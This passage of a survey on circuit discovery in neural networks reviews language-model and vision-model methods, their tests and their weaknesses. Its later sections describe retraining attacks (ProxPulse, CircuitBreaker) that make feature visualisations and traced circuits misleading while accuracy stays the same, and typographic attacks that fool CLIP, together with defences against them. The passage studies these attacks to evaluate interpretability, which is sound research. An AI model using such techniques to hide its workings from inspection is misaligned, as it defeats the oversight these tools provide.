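Two circuits can also share few edges and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. Four versions of the task use words from different frequency ranges, from rare to very common, and a fifth mixes them. Running ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on three samples of each version in each model gave 75 circuits for what should be a single behaviour.

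| Model | Similarity, same word range | Similarity, different word ranges | Benefit that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits for different word ranges were slightly less alike than circuits for the same range. But in the largest model, even two circuits for the same range shared well under half their edges, so a difference in edges alone doesn't show that the model has special machinery for rare words.

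The last column shows whether the differences matter. The researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five versions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the word range they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. So the edges that looked specific to one word range gave 97 per cent of the same benefit on the rest.

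These edges were also unstable. Only 1 to 2 per cent appeared in all three samples, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to every version. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five versions alone recovered essentially all of the full circuits' accuracy.

Whole circuits were less interchangeable than this suggests. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common ones, but those found with common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers think this is because the rarer-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. When they repeated the study with verb agreement, the rarer-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

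To check that their test could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small transformers that use two mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and that answering from the table depended on the MLP blocks. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

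This makes the copying result more convincing, although the test could still miss finer differences. For example, these circuits don't distinguish positions, so they would look the same if the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common ones.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to look significant by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

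*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Many internal measurements passed the usual 5 per cent test of significance, and a probe trained on the network's activations did better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive.

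A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the first result. The second is harder to dismiss, because even random weights preserve some information about which words are in a sentence, and the probe may have learned to use it. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits produced plausible explanations of random networks.

The simplest safeguard is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and see whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty copies are just enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether its training matters.

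A comparison with random networks can show that a circuit depends on what the model learned. If two circuits both pass this test, as those for rare and common words in Pythia do, the comparison gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Voting on each part of a circuit

Anani and colleagues tackle instability by making a circuit prove that it doesn't depend on a few examples. Suppose we want a circuit for digital watches and have 50 photographs of them. Their procedure works with any search method:

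1. Delete each photograph at random with probability *p*.
2. Run the search on the photographs that remain and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selected each component.
4. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold *t*, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is reliably above *t*. Otherwise, abstain.

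The final circuit leaves out every component the procedure abstains on. In the watch example, the included neurons responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the neurons that the procedure abstained on responded to hands and wrists, which appear in only some of the photographs.

The procedure comes with a guarantee about how many examples someone could add, delete or replace. This number is called the radius:

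*r* = floor( log(1.5 − *t*) / log *p* )

If someone changes *r* examples, the random deletions remove all of them with probability *p*ʳ. When that happens, the search gets the same input as it would have without the change. The change can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A component that starts with a share of *t* keeps at least half the votes as long as *t* − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for *r* gives the formula.

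With *t* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5. With *p* = 0.5 it gives 0.86, so the radius is 0 and there is no guarantee against even a single change. The next table compares these values with some of Anani and colleagues' settings.

| Setting | *t* | *p* | Radius | Examples left on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
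| Image classifiers | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | 20 of 50 |
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 of 50 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9 | 5 of 100 |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 0.90 | 0.99 | 50 | 1 of 100 |

A larger radius requires deleting more examples, which leaves fewer for the search. The last row is an extreme case. If each of 100 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of deletion, about 37 per cent of the samples contain no prompts. An edge can then get 90 per cent of the votes only if the search sometimes selects it from an empty sample. With 50 photographs, large radii also made the image circuits noticeably worse, but with 1,000 photographs the circuits worked well up to a radius of 59.

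### What the guarantee covers

Anani and colleagues state in their summary that the circuit stays the same after any permitted change, but the proof behind their formula shows only that an included component keeps its majority. With the image settings, one changed photograph could lower a component's share from 96 to 56 per cent. The component would still have a majority, but a new run would abstain on it. The proof doesn't cover components on which the first run abstained, so one of those could also enter the circuit.

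A stable result can also be wrong. If a search method ignored the photographs and always returned the same ten neurons, every vote would be unanimous, and all ten would receive the guarantee even if they had nothing to do with watches. A more realistic search could make a similar mistake. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, neurons for water might win nearly every vote.

Other evidence therefore has to show that the circuits are good. Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101 and measured how often each circuit alone recognised its class. They also tested the circuits on sets of photographs that differ from those used in the search. Each figure below is for the circuit size that did best on that set.

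| Test photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, using 27 to 42 per cent of the channels compared with 40 to 70 per cent for the ordinary ones. The certified circuits did much better than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 votes, so the strict threshold helps.

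However, these scores are a poor measure of whether a circuit explains the network. The test for a crocodile circuit uses only photographs of crocodiles, so a circuit that called everything a crocodile would score 100 per cent. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits are right 94 per cent of the time, so the circuits aren't reproducing what the network does with those photographs.

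The gains were much smaller in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where the best accuracy of certified circuits was within about 2 percentage points of that of ordinary circuits on all the image sets. In GPT-2 small, where the components were edges and the search method was EAP-IG, both kinds of circuit reached 100 per cent accuracy on three tasks, but the certified ones had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. On a harder version of the names task with added distractions, certification raised accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent.

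### Redundancy, noise or a badly posed question

Researchers might find many circuits for one behaviour because the model really has several ways of producing it, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest. A model with two complete, separate circuits should still manage the task after losing one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing any one of the 75 circuits cut accuracy to less than half a per cent. This counts against a complete second circuit elsewhere in the model, although the corrupted values used for the removal might also have disrupted the remaining edges. It's more plausible that the models have a shared core with some interchangeable paths around it. The researchers say redundancy is consistent with their results, but they would have to ablate several circuits to establish it.

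Noise in the search is a simpler explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. ACDC and EAP-IG both found different edges for different samples of the same task. If noise is the cause, keeping only the edges found in most runs should help, and in the Pythia models it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Certification goes further, producing image circuits with an average similarity of 0.973 across 40 repetitions with different random deletions.

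But noise can't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit on the same inputs instead of estimating. They found that 85 different subcircuits in that network compute XOR perfectly. A better search would only have found the same 85 faster.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state such questions more precisely. Researchers should specify which explanations they allow, which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, and how they measure its mistakes. The error of an explanation *e* is then

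*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. For an ordinary faithfulness test, the allowed explanations are subgraphs, and the only question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated. That is often too little to single out one circuit.

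Running more tests can break the tie, as swapping two gates at once did in the made-up network. Preferring the smallest circuit can also help, but not when two identical neurons do the same job, because the circuits containing one or the other are the same size. When a tie remains, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

If a behaviour has several circuits, whether that matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict a model's answers could likewise use any of several equally accurate circuits. But an arbitrary choice isn't safe when the goal is to remove a dangerous behaviour by cutting edges, because the model might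 still produce the behaviour by a route that the chosen circuit leaves out.

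## How are circuits in vision models found by selecting units?

Most of the edge-by-edge searches described so far come from work on language models. In image models, researchers have usually chosen units first, such as neurons, channels or clusters of similar activations, and then asked how those units affect each other. Żukowska and colleagues call the resulting circuits "fundamentally node-based" and object that they show which parts of a network matter but not how information moves between them. This objection applies to some of these methods much more than others, since most of them score connections and one selects only connections.

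### Keeping the weights that one feature needs

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, pick one channel in a convolutional network and remove as many of the kernels leading to it as they can without changing its activations. A kernel is a small grid of weights that joins one channel to another, so each kernel is an edge in the circuit. The researchers don't retrain the network afterwards, because they want a circuit that was already in it.

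There are far too many combinations of kernels to try, so they score each kernel separately and keep the best. One of their scores is

score = average of |*w* × ∂*f*/∂*w*| over the weights *w* in the kernel

where *f* is the activation of the chosen channel. A kernel with large weights still scores zero if changing them wouldn't affect the channel. The three scores of this type that the team tried did about equally well, and all of them beat choosing the kernels with the largest weights.

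The test compares the channel's activations in the pruned and original networks over 2,000 photographs. In a version of AlexNet (an early image classifier) trained to rely on fewer weights, all 896 channels tested kept a correlation above 0.99 when half of the relevant kernels remained. Some channels need far fewer, including one for which 13 of the original 12,864 kernels were enough to give highly correlated activations. This small circuit mostly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the channel's feature visualisation suggested something complicated. Correlation ignores scale, so a circuit that halved every activation would still have a correlation of 1.

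The method can also address Cammarata's question about the neuron for cats and cars: whether a polysemantic neuron detects one shared feature or two separate ones. Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet channel that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned it once to preserve its response to terriers and once to preserve its response to cylinders. Each circuit lost the other response much sooner than its own, whereas either circuit should have preserved both if they came from a shared feature. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and diverged after that. When the team divided the same images into two random mixtures, the circuits for the two halves were nearly identical. A list of nodes couldn't have shown the split between terriers and cylinders, because the channel is one node in both circuits.

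These circuits stop at the chosen channel. They explain how the network computes a feature, but not what it does with the feature afterwards.

### Tracing a concept from layer to layer

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start with a few images of a concept and choose a fixed number of neurons in each layer. They score the link from neuron *m* to neuron *n* in the next layer as

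score(*m* → *n*) = |*a*ₘ| × ∂‖*n*‖/∂*a*ₘ

averaged over the images. The first part is how active *m* is, and the second is how much the output of *n* grows when *m* becomes more active. The search then sweeps back and forth through the layers. At each layer it keeps the neurons with the highest total score to those already chosen next door, and it stops when the choice no longer changes. With five neurons per layer and 100 pictures of cars, it found every neuron in the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, along with other car detectors.

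To test such circuits, the team made composite pictures of two objects, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas, and trained InceptionV1 to name the pair. To cut the circuit for one object, they set its first-layer neurons to zero, let the second layer respond, and then restored every second-layer neuron outside the circuit to its original value. This removes only the signals that the circuit's first-layer neurons send to its second-layer neurons. After the team cut the sports-car circuit, the network responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. Cutting neurons chosen at random or by the size of their weights made almost no difference. The method tests connections, but it cuts all the circuit's links between the two layers at once.

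Rajaram and colleagues got their best-known result from a different intervention, removing a circuit for text from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can misclassify an object when someone writes a misleading word on it. Removing the circuit raised CLIP's accuracy from 3 to 87 per cent on traffic lights overlaid with the name of the wrong colour. The team set the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer and held all other neurons at their original values. As the algorithm is written, every neuron in the circuit's last layer ends up either at zero or at its original value, whatever happened in earlier layers. The test is therefore equivalent to removing the circuit's neurons from that layer alone, and it provides no evidence about the links leading to them.

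Later defences against the same attack have also selected nodes. *Dyslexify* (2025) defines a circuit as a subset of CLIP's attention heads, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the heads responsible for processing written words. A list of heads may be enough if the only goal is to stop CLIP from reading the label.

### Links between clusters, and a path without links

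*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses clusters of activations as nodes, because a concept can be spread over many channels. It divides images of a class into regions according to the network's activations, runs each region through the network separately, and groups the regions that produce similar activations. For tow trucks, one group might contain wheels and another asphalt.

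They then score the link between an earlier and a later concept by nudging the earlier layer in the direction of the earlier concept. The score is the share of the later concept's image regions whose activations move closer to the centre of that concept's cluster. If 40 out of 50 regions move closer, the score is 0.8 regardless of how far they move, so it measures the effect's consistency rather than its size.

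Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by subtracting a randomly chosen concept's direction at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They tested the links only by correlation and never cut one to measure the effect. Concepts with stronger paths to the class also tended to produce higher scores for that class when the network was given them alone. They define the strength of a path as the average of its link scores, so a path with scores of 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.67 even though one of its links has no support.

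The maps are still useful for comparing layers. In three networks that the team mapped from beginning to end, the number of concepts for a class peaked at around 20 and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. A map can also suggest where a mistake began. When ResNet-50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the regions showing the tricycle's folding hood already resembled rickshaw concepts by the second of the four layers.

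In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose one MLP neuron in each layer, so a path through ViT-Base contains 12 of its 36,864 hidden neurons. To score a set of neurons, they raise all its activations together from zero to their actual values and measure how sensitive the probability of the right class is to them along the way. They do not score the links between neurons. The search starts at the first layer and, in each layer, adds the neuron that raises the joint score most.

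| Neurons set to zero | Change in accuracy, supervised ViT-Base | Change in accuracy, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Most active neuron in each layer | +0.07 points | −2.80 points |
| Path chosen by an earlier gradient method | −0.50 points | −15.67 points |
| Path chosen by joint score | −2.40 points | −26.50 points |

MAE has nearly the same structure as ViT-Base, but its training began with filling in missing parts of images. Doubling the chosen neurons' values had the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 2.04 and 7.28 points. These are large effects for 12 neurons, especially in MAE. But they don't show that information flows along the path, because the results would look the same if each neuron affected the answer without influencing the next.

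The joint score is also hard to interpret. Its formula multiplies the sum of the neurons' values by the sum of their sensitivities, so a very active neuron's value is also multiplied by other neurons' sensitivities. In the largest model the average score is 1.01, but a probability can change by at most 1.

### Several circuits for one image

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) look for a separate circuit for each concept in an image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. The search starts with neurons whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1 per cent compared with other images. It works forwards from each of these neurons one layer at a time, adding only links that pass two tests.

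For the "neuron sensitivity" test, the team sets the earlier neuron to zero and measures how far each neuron in the next layer falls. It counts any rise as zero and divides each fall by the total. A made-up case with three neurons in the next layer looks like this:

| Next neuron | Activation before | Activation after | Fall | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock face | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
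| Round sign | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Grass | 1 | 2 | 0 (it rises) | 0 |

A statistical method for identifying extreme values sets the cut-off, so only unusually strong links pass. Inhibitory links, such as the one to the grass neuron, can never pass.

The "semantic flow" test compares the images that most strongly activate each of the two neurons. If 20 of the earlier neuron's top 50 images are also among the later neuron's top 50, the score is 0.4. The link passes if this score is above the average for the later layer. Kwon and colleagues added this test because a neuron can strongly affect another that seems unrelated to it, which makes the link hard to interpret. But the test favours links that pass a concept along over those that build a new one. In the made-up zebra network, the images that most strongly activate the stripes neuron might be mostly fabrics and tigers. The link from stripes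 to striped horse could then fail, even though the network can't recognise zebras without it.

Links that merely copy a signal easily pass this test. In Kwon and colleagues' diagrams for ResNet-50, one circuit follows channel 861 through several consecutive blocks. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, much as a transformer adds to its residual stream. Setting a channel to zero therefore tends to lower the same channel in the next block, even if that block doesn't use it. A thick line between the two may show only that the network carried the signal forward.

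### Removing the neurons and the links

The team tested the circuits by setting the neurons in them to zero for 100 random ImageNet images and recording the average logit (the raw score that the network converts to a probability). For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random, or only from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed | Circuits removed |
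|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. In three vision transformers, removing the circuits lowered accuracy by an average of 33.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random neurons.

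Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete. However, a test of faithfulness normally runs the circuit alone, and they removed only as many outside neurons as the circuit contained. Their comparison also favours the circuits, because the search starts from neurons that are unusually active on the image, and zeroing an active neuron removes more activation than zeroing a nearly inactive one. Rajaram and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing their circuits with the most active neurons, and the circuits still had a much larger effect.

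Kwon and colleagues also tested removing links instead of neurons. In the last block of ResNet-50, they deleted links in order of sensitivity score, strongest first, and performance fell steadily. When they restored the links in the same order, performance recovered. They ran the same test on the method of Rajaram and colleagues, which ranks links by gradients. Its curves were slightly steeper, which suggests that it was a little better at putting the most important links first. Kwon and colleagues' own method, Granular Concept Circuits, caused the larger fall overall. They attribute this to covering many concepts in the image instead of one class, though removing more of what the network uses would be expected to lower performance more. The experiment supports the overall ranking of links in one block, but it doesn't show that any particular link belongs in a circuit.

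The team also showed the circuits to 33 people, who rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5 and the diversity of the concepts at 4.0. Circuits meant to capture what several images had in common scored 4.45. More than 90 per cent of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70 per cent thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. These answers show that people find the diagrams sensible, but not whether the network works as drawn, because participants saw only pictures.

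A better sign that the circuits are useful comes from an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 classified as a soccer ball. Setting a circuit for soccer balls to zero raised the score for schipperke, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit for schipperke-like features.

### Does the charge hold?

| Method | Unit selected | Link score | Intervention in the test | Main result |
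|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | Kernels leading to one channel | How sensitive the channel is to the kernel | Zero all other kernels | 13 of 12,864 kernels closely track one channel |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Fixed number of neurons per layer | Activation times gradient | Zero the neurons, or cut all links between two layers together | CLIP accuracy under attack rises from 3% to 87% |
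| Kowal and colleagues | Clusters of activations | Share of image regions that move towards the later concept | Subtract concept directions | About two concepts per class in the last layer |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | One MLP neuron per layer | None | Zero or double the neurons | Accuracy falls by 2.4 to 26.5 points in four models |
| Kwon and colleagues | Neurons linked to a highly active one | Fall in the next neuron, plus shared top images | Zero the neurons; delete ranked links in one block | Logit falls by 8.6, against 2.4 for random neurons |

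Żukowska and colleagues apply the charge to the first four of these methods, as well as to PURE and Certified Circuits, but don't discuss Granular Concept Circuits. The charge is right about neuron paths but not about the pruned circuits of Hamblin and colleagues, where the selected kernels are edges and the test runs the network with only those edges. For the other methods, the real weakness is in the tests.

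A small network shows why scoring links and then removing neurons isn't enough. Suppose *B* and *P* are both 1:

```
Q = B
R = P
score = Q + R
```

Suppose someone draws a circuit with an arrow from *P* to *Q*, but *P* actually affects the score only through *R*. Setting both *P* and *Q* to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0. This doesn't confirm the arrow, because the result would be the same with or without it.

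The sensitivity score of Kwon and colleagues would reveal this mistake, because setting *P* to zero leaves *Q* unchanged. For a single neuron in the next layer, setting *P* to zero is the same as cutting the link between them, since the neuron's other inputs stay the same. The score therefore measures the effect of an intervention on a link, even though the method looks like a way of choosing neurons. However, it measures the effect on the next neuron, not on the network's answer. A strong link could still make no difference to the answer if another route cancels its effect.

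None of these five methods builds its circuits by edge patching, which would measure each link's effect on the output. Rajaram and colleagues come closest in an additional experiment, where they patched every path in the car circuit with activations from a picture of a banana. This changed the output more than patching circuits chosen by other methods did, but it tested the whole circuit rather than each link separately.

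Żukowska and colleagues have a stronger point about which links are possible. The methods of Rajaram and colleagues and of Kwon and colleagues link only neighbouring layers, but a transformer's residual stream also connects layers that are far apart. A graph with edges only between neighbouring layers can at best show such a connection as a chain of neurons through the layers in between.

### Altering the pictures without altering the answers

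In almost all of these studies, readers learn what a node means from the photographs that activate it most or from an image made by feature visualisation. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) tested whether retraining a network could change these images without changing its classifications.

Their first attack, ProxPulse, trains the network so that every channel in a layer responds very strongly to a few chosen images and their close variations, while the network's outputs stay near their original values. After an attack on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, most channels in that layer had the same top-activating photographs and nearly the same feature visualisations. Accuracy fell only from 56.5 to 56.0 per cent.

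The attack changed the channels' ordinary behaviour less than the pictures suggested. The team ranked photographs by how strongly they activated each channel, and the rankings before and after the attack had an average correlation of 0.75. A picture of a neuron's strongest responses leaves out the rest of its behaviour, and this attack mainly changed the strongest responses. An attack on the previous layer gave a correlation of −0.28, so that attack changed the channels' ordinary behaviour too.

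The attack changed circuits less than it changed feature visualisations. Nanfack and colleagues used the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues on one of the attacked channels, and the circuit still contained at least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer. When they kept only 30 per cent of the kernels, the channel's feature visualisation again resembled the original, so in this case tracing the connections revealed a change that was not visible in the pictures.

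The team then designed CircuitBreaker to attack the circuits directly. It retrains the network so that the highest-scoring kernels drop down the ranking, while the target channel keeps its original feature visualisation. The team attacked ten channels in each of three AlexNet layers, one channel at a time. In earlier layers, the new kernel rankings correlated only weakly with the old ones, and different channels appeared in the diagrams. Accuracy stayed about the same. The old and new circuits both looked plausible, so a person inspecting them would have had little reason to doubt either.

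The new circuit may be correct, because CircuitBreaker alters the weights and the retrained network may compute the channel differently. When more than half of the kernels were kept, the new circuits preserved the channel's activations about as well as the old ones had. But the attack may instead have made the scores misleading, since it trains against them directly. Removing the old and new kernels separately in the retrained network would help distinguish these explanations. The attack was less successful when it targeted several circuits at once without sacrificing accuracy.

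A convincing set of pictures is weak evidence for a circuit. This matters especially for Granular Concept Circuits, because top images determine both which links the search accepts and how people label the neurons. After an attack like ProxPulse, most channels in a layer would share the same top images, so the semantic flow test could hardly distinguish them, even where they still behaved differently on ordinary photographs.

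## Do explicit connections improve circuits in image models?

Researchers can rely less on pictures of neurons if they choose connections by their effect on the network's answer. Żukowska and colleagues did this for vision transformers in April 2026 using Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). Two other studies, one of vision transformers and one of image generators, traced connections to choose which features to examine or change. Together, the three studies give fairly good evidence that connections help researchers find the important parts of a network. They give much weaker evidence that a list of edges explains more than a list of nodes, because none compares an edge-level circuit with a node-level one.

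### Removing the object from the picture

Researchers can corrupt a sentence about Mary and John by swapping the names. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), pairs of original and corrupted inputs are feasible to make for tasks built from templates but much harder for more natural tasks. Photographs are hard to corrupt this way because an object such as a zebra covers many patches, and no single patch represents it.

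Adding random noise is the easiest option, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the result depends heavily on the amount. With slightly too little noise, the model can still recover the right answer. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compares noise with pairs of nearly identical images, one safe and one unsafe, in models that judge whether a scene is safe. Noise gave a weaker contrast than the pairs, although the two methods agreed in the runs where noise changed the verdict. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces noise with pairs of images that differ in meaning.

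Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs of each class, all of which the model classified correctly. They paired each photograph with a copy in which the object was cut out and the gap painted over, a technique called inpainting.

Both versions of the photograph have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has almost the same value in both runs, and the search removes it. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But the circuit can still benefit from the background without including any edges for it. If a model recognises zebras partly by the dry grass around them, the edges outside the circuit still carry evidence of the grass, because their values come from the inpainted photograph. An accurate circuit therefore explains what the object adds to the answer, which may be less than everything the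 model uses.

Inpainting can also introduce errors. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which uses inpainted photographs to compare how people and models describe scenes, notes that the inpainting model fills the gap with whatever it predicts and may change more than the object. To address this, the researchers remade all their images with a very different inpainting model, and the main patterns remained. Repeating the Vi-CD search with a second inpainting model would show whether its circuits depend on the inpainting.

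### A smaller graph

Like ACDC, Vi-CD removes edges one at a time. It uses the simplified graph of about 2,000 edges, in which all the heads in a layer share one receiving node.

The simplification makes the search practical, but the edges are less specific. A Vi-CD circuit can show that a head in layer 2 sends a signal to the attention part of layer 7, but not which of the 12 heads there uses the signal, or whether it affects where that head attends or what it copies.

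Vi-CD keeps an edge if cutting it changes the score for the correct class by more than a threshold, whereas ACDC usually measures KL divergence. Żukowska and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept more than 80 per cent of the model's performance. In ViT-Base, the thresholds ranged from 0.016 for miniature poodles to 0.072 for garbage trucks, so differences in circuit size between classes may partly reflect the thresholds.

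In ViT-Base, Vi-CD's circuits were almost perfectly accurate with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG, the gradient method that did well on language models, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Its simpler predecessor, EAP, did little better than a random choice of edges. Vi-CD also did much better than both methods in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. However, Vi-CD is slower because it has to patch every edge at least once.

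The tenfold improvement is large, and it shows that Vi-CD chooses edges better than EAP-IG does. But every method in the comparison selects edges, so the result doesn't show that choosing edges is better than choosing nodes. To test that, researchers could use the same photographs to search for heads and MLP blocks, keep all the connections among them, and compare the resulting circuit with Vi-CD's at equal accuracy. The node-level circuit would probably contain more edges, and researchers would then have to find out whether the extra edges help the model recognize the class in question.

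### Would the zebra circuit recognise a horse?

Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness by accuracy on photographs of the circuit's own class. A circuit that always favoured its class would therefore get a perfect score, as with the certified circuits for crocodiles. Their definition also allows such a circuit, because it limits how far performance may fall but not how far it may rise.

A made-up network shows how an honest search could produce such a circuit. Three nodes add to the scores for zebra and horse:

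```
A (horse outline):   zebra +2,  horse +1
B (stripes):         zebra +1
C (plain coat):                 horse +2
```

Suppose the search uses only photographs of zebras. C is inactive in all of them, both before and after inpainting, so cutting its edge changes nothing. The search removes that edge and keeps the edges from A and B.

| Photograph | Active nodes | Full network (zebra, horse) | Zebra circuit (zebra, horse) |
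|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | A, B | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Horse | A, C | 2, 3 | 2, 1 |

The circuit matches the full network exactly on zebras, but it also classifies every horse as a zebra, an error that a test using only zebra photographs can't reveal.

Żukowska and colleagues did test pairs of classes. They merged the circuits for two classes and ran the result on photographs of both, using random edges for comparison. They conclude that merged circuits can distinguish two classes without further training. This is evidence that the circuits contain information about their classes, but it doesn't rule out the problem with the zebra circuit. In the made-up network, a search on horses would keep A and C. Merging that circuit with the zebra circuit gives A, B and C, which classifies both animals correctly even though the zebra circuit alone gets every horse wrong.

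The test is also easier because its classes come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. A more direct test would run the zebra circuit on photographs of horses, using inpainted versions of the same photographs for the corrupted values, and count how often it outputs "zebra".

Other results suggest the circuits are partly specific to their classes. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. However, when the team searched for circuits that separate two classes, most of the edges it found also appeared in the circuits for both classes. The team counted an edge as belonging to a class if any of the repeated searches for that class found it, which makes the overlap look larger. Even so, much of a "zebra circuit"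 may consist of edges that the model uses to recognise many kinds of object.

### Repeated searches

Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches for each class, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. Any two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. At a similarity of 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges would share about 165 of them. Across the classes, 34.5 per cent of edges appeared in at least 90 per cent of searches.

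Edges that start at attention heads were much less stable than the rest, and they make up more than 90% of the edges in the graph.

The team attributes the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. But the circuits became steadily more similar as the samples grew from 8 to 128 photographs, which we would also expect if small samples made the search noisy. To help separate these explanations, researchers could remove the edges found in only one circuit and check whether those found only in another can replace them.

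### Steering CLIP away from written words

Żukowska and colleagues also used their circuits to stop CLIP from misclassifying an object because of a word written over it. They reversed the usual pairing for this search, using the photograph with the word as the clean input and the original as the corrupted one, so that the circuit traces the word's influence. They used 13 words that often fooled the model. "Orange" in large letters fooled it 56.5 per cent of the time, while "projectile" never did.

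They then estimated how the word changed the output of each sender in the circuit. For each position in the image, they averaged the difference between the sender's normalised outputs with and without the word, which gave a direction *v*. On new photographs they reduced the part of the sender's output *h* that pointed in this direction:

*c* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|²

new output = *h* − *α* ReLU(*c*) *v*

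The strength *α* controls how much of that part they remove. If *h* is (3, 4), *v* is (1, 0) and *α* is 1, then *c* is 3 and the new output is (0, 4). If *h* is (−3, 4), the ReLU turns the negative *c* into zero, so the output doesn't change.

| Placement of text | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
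| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
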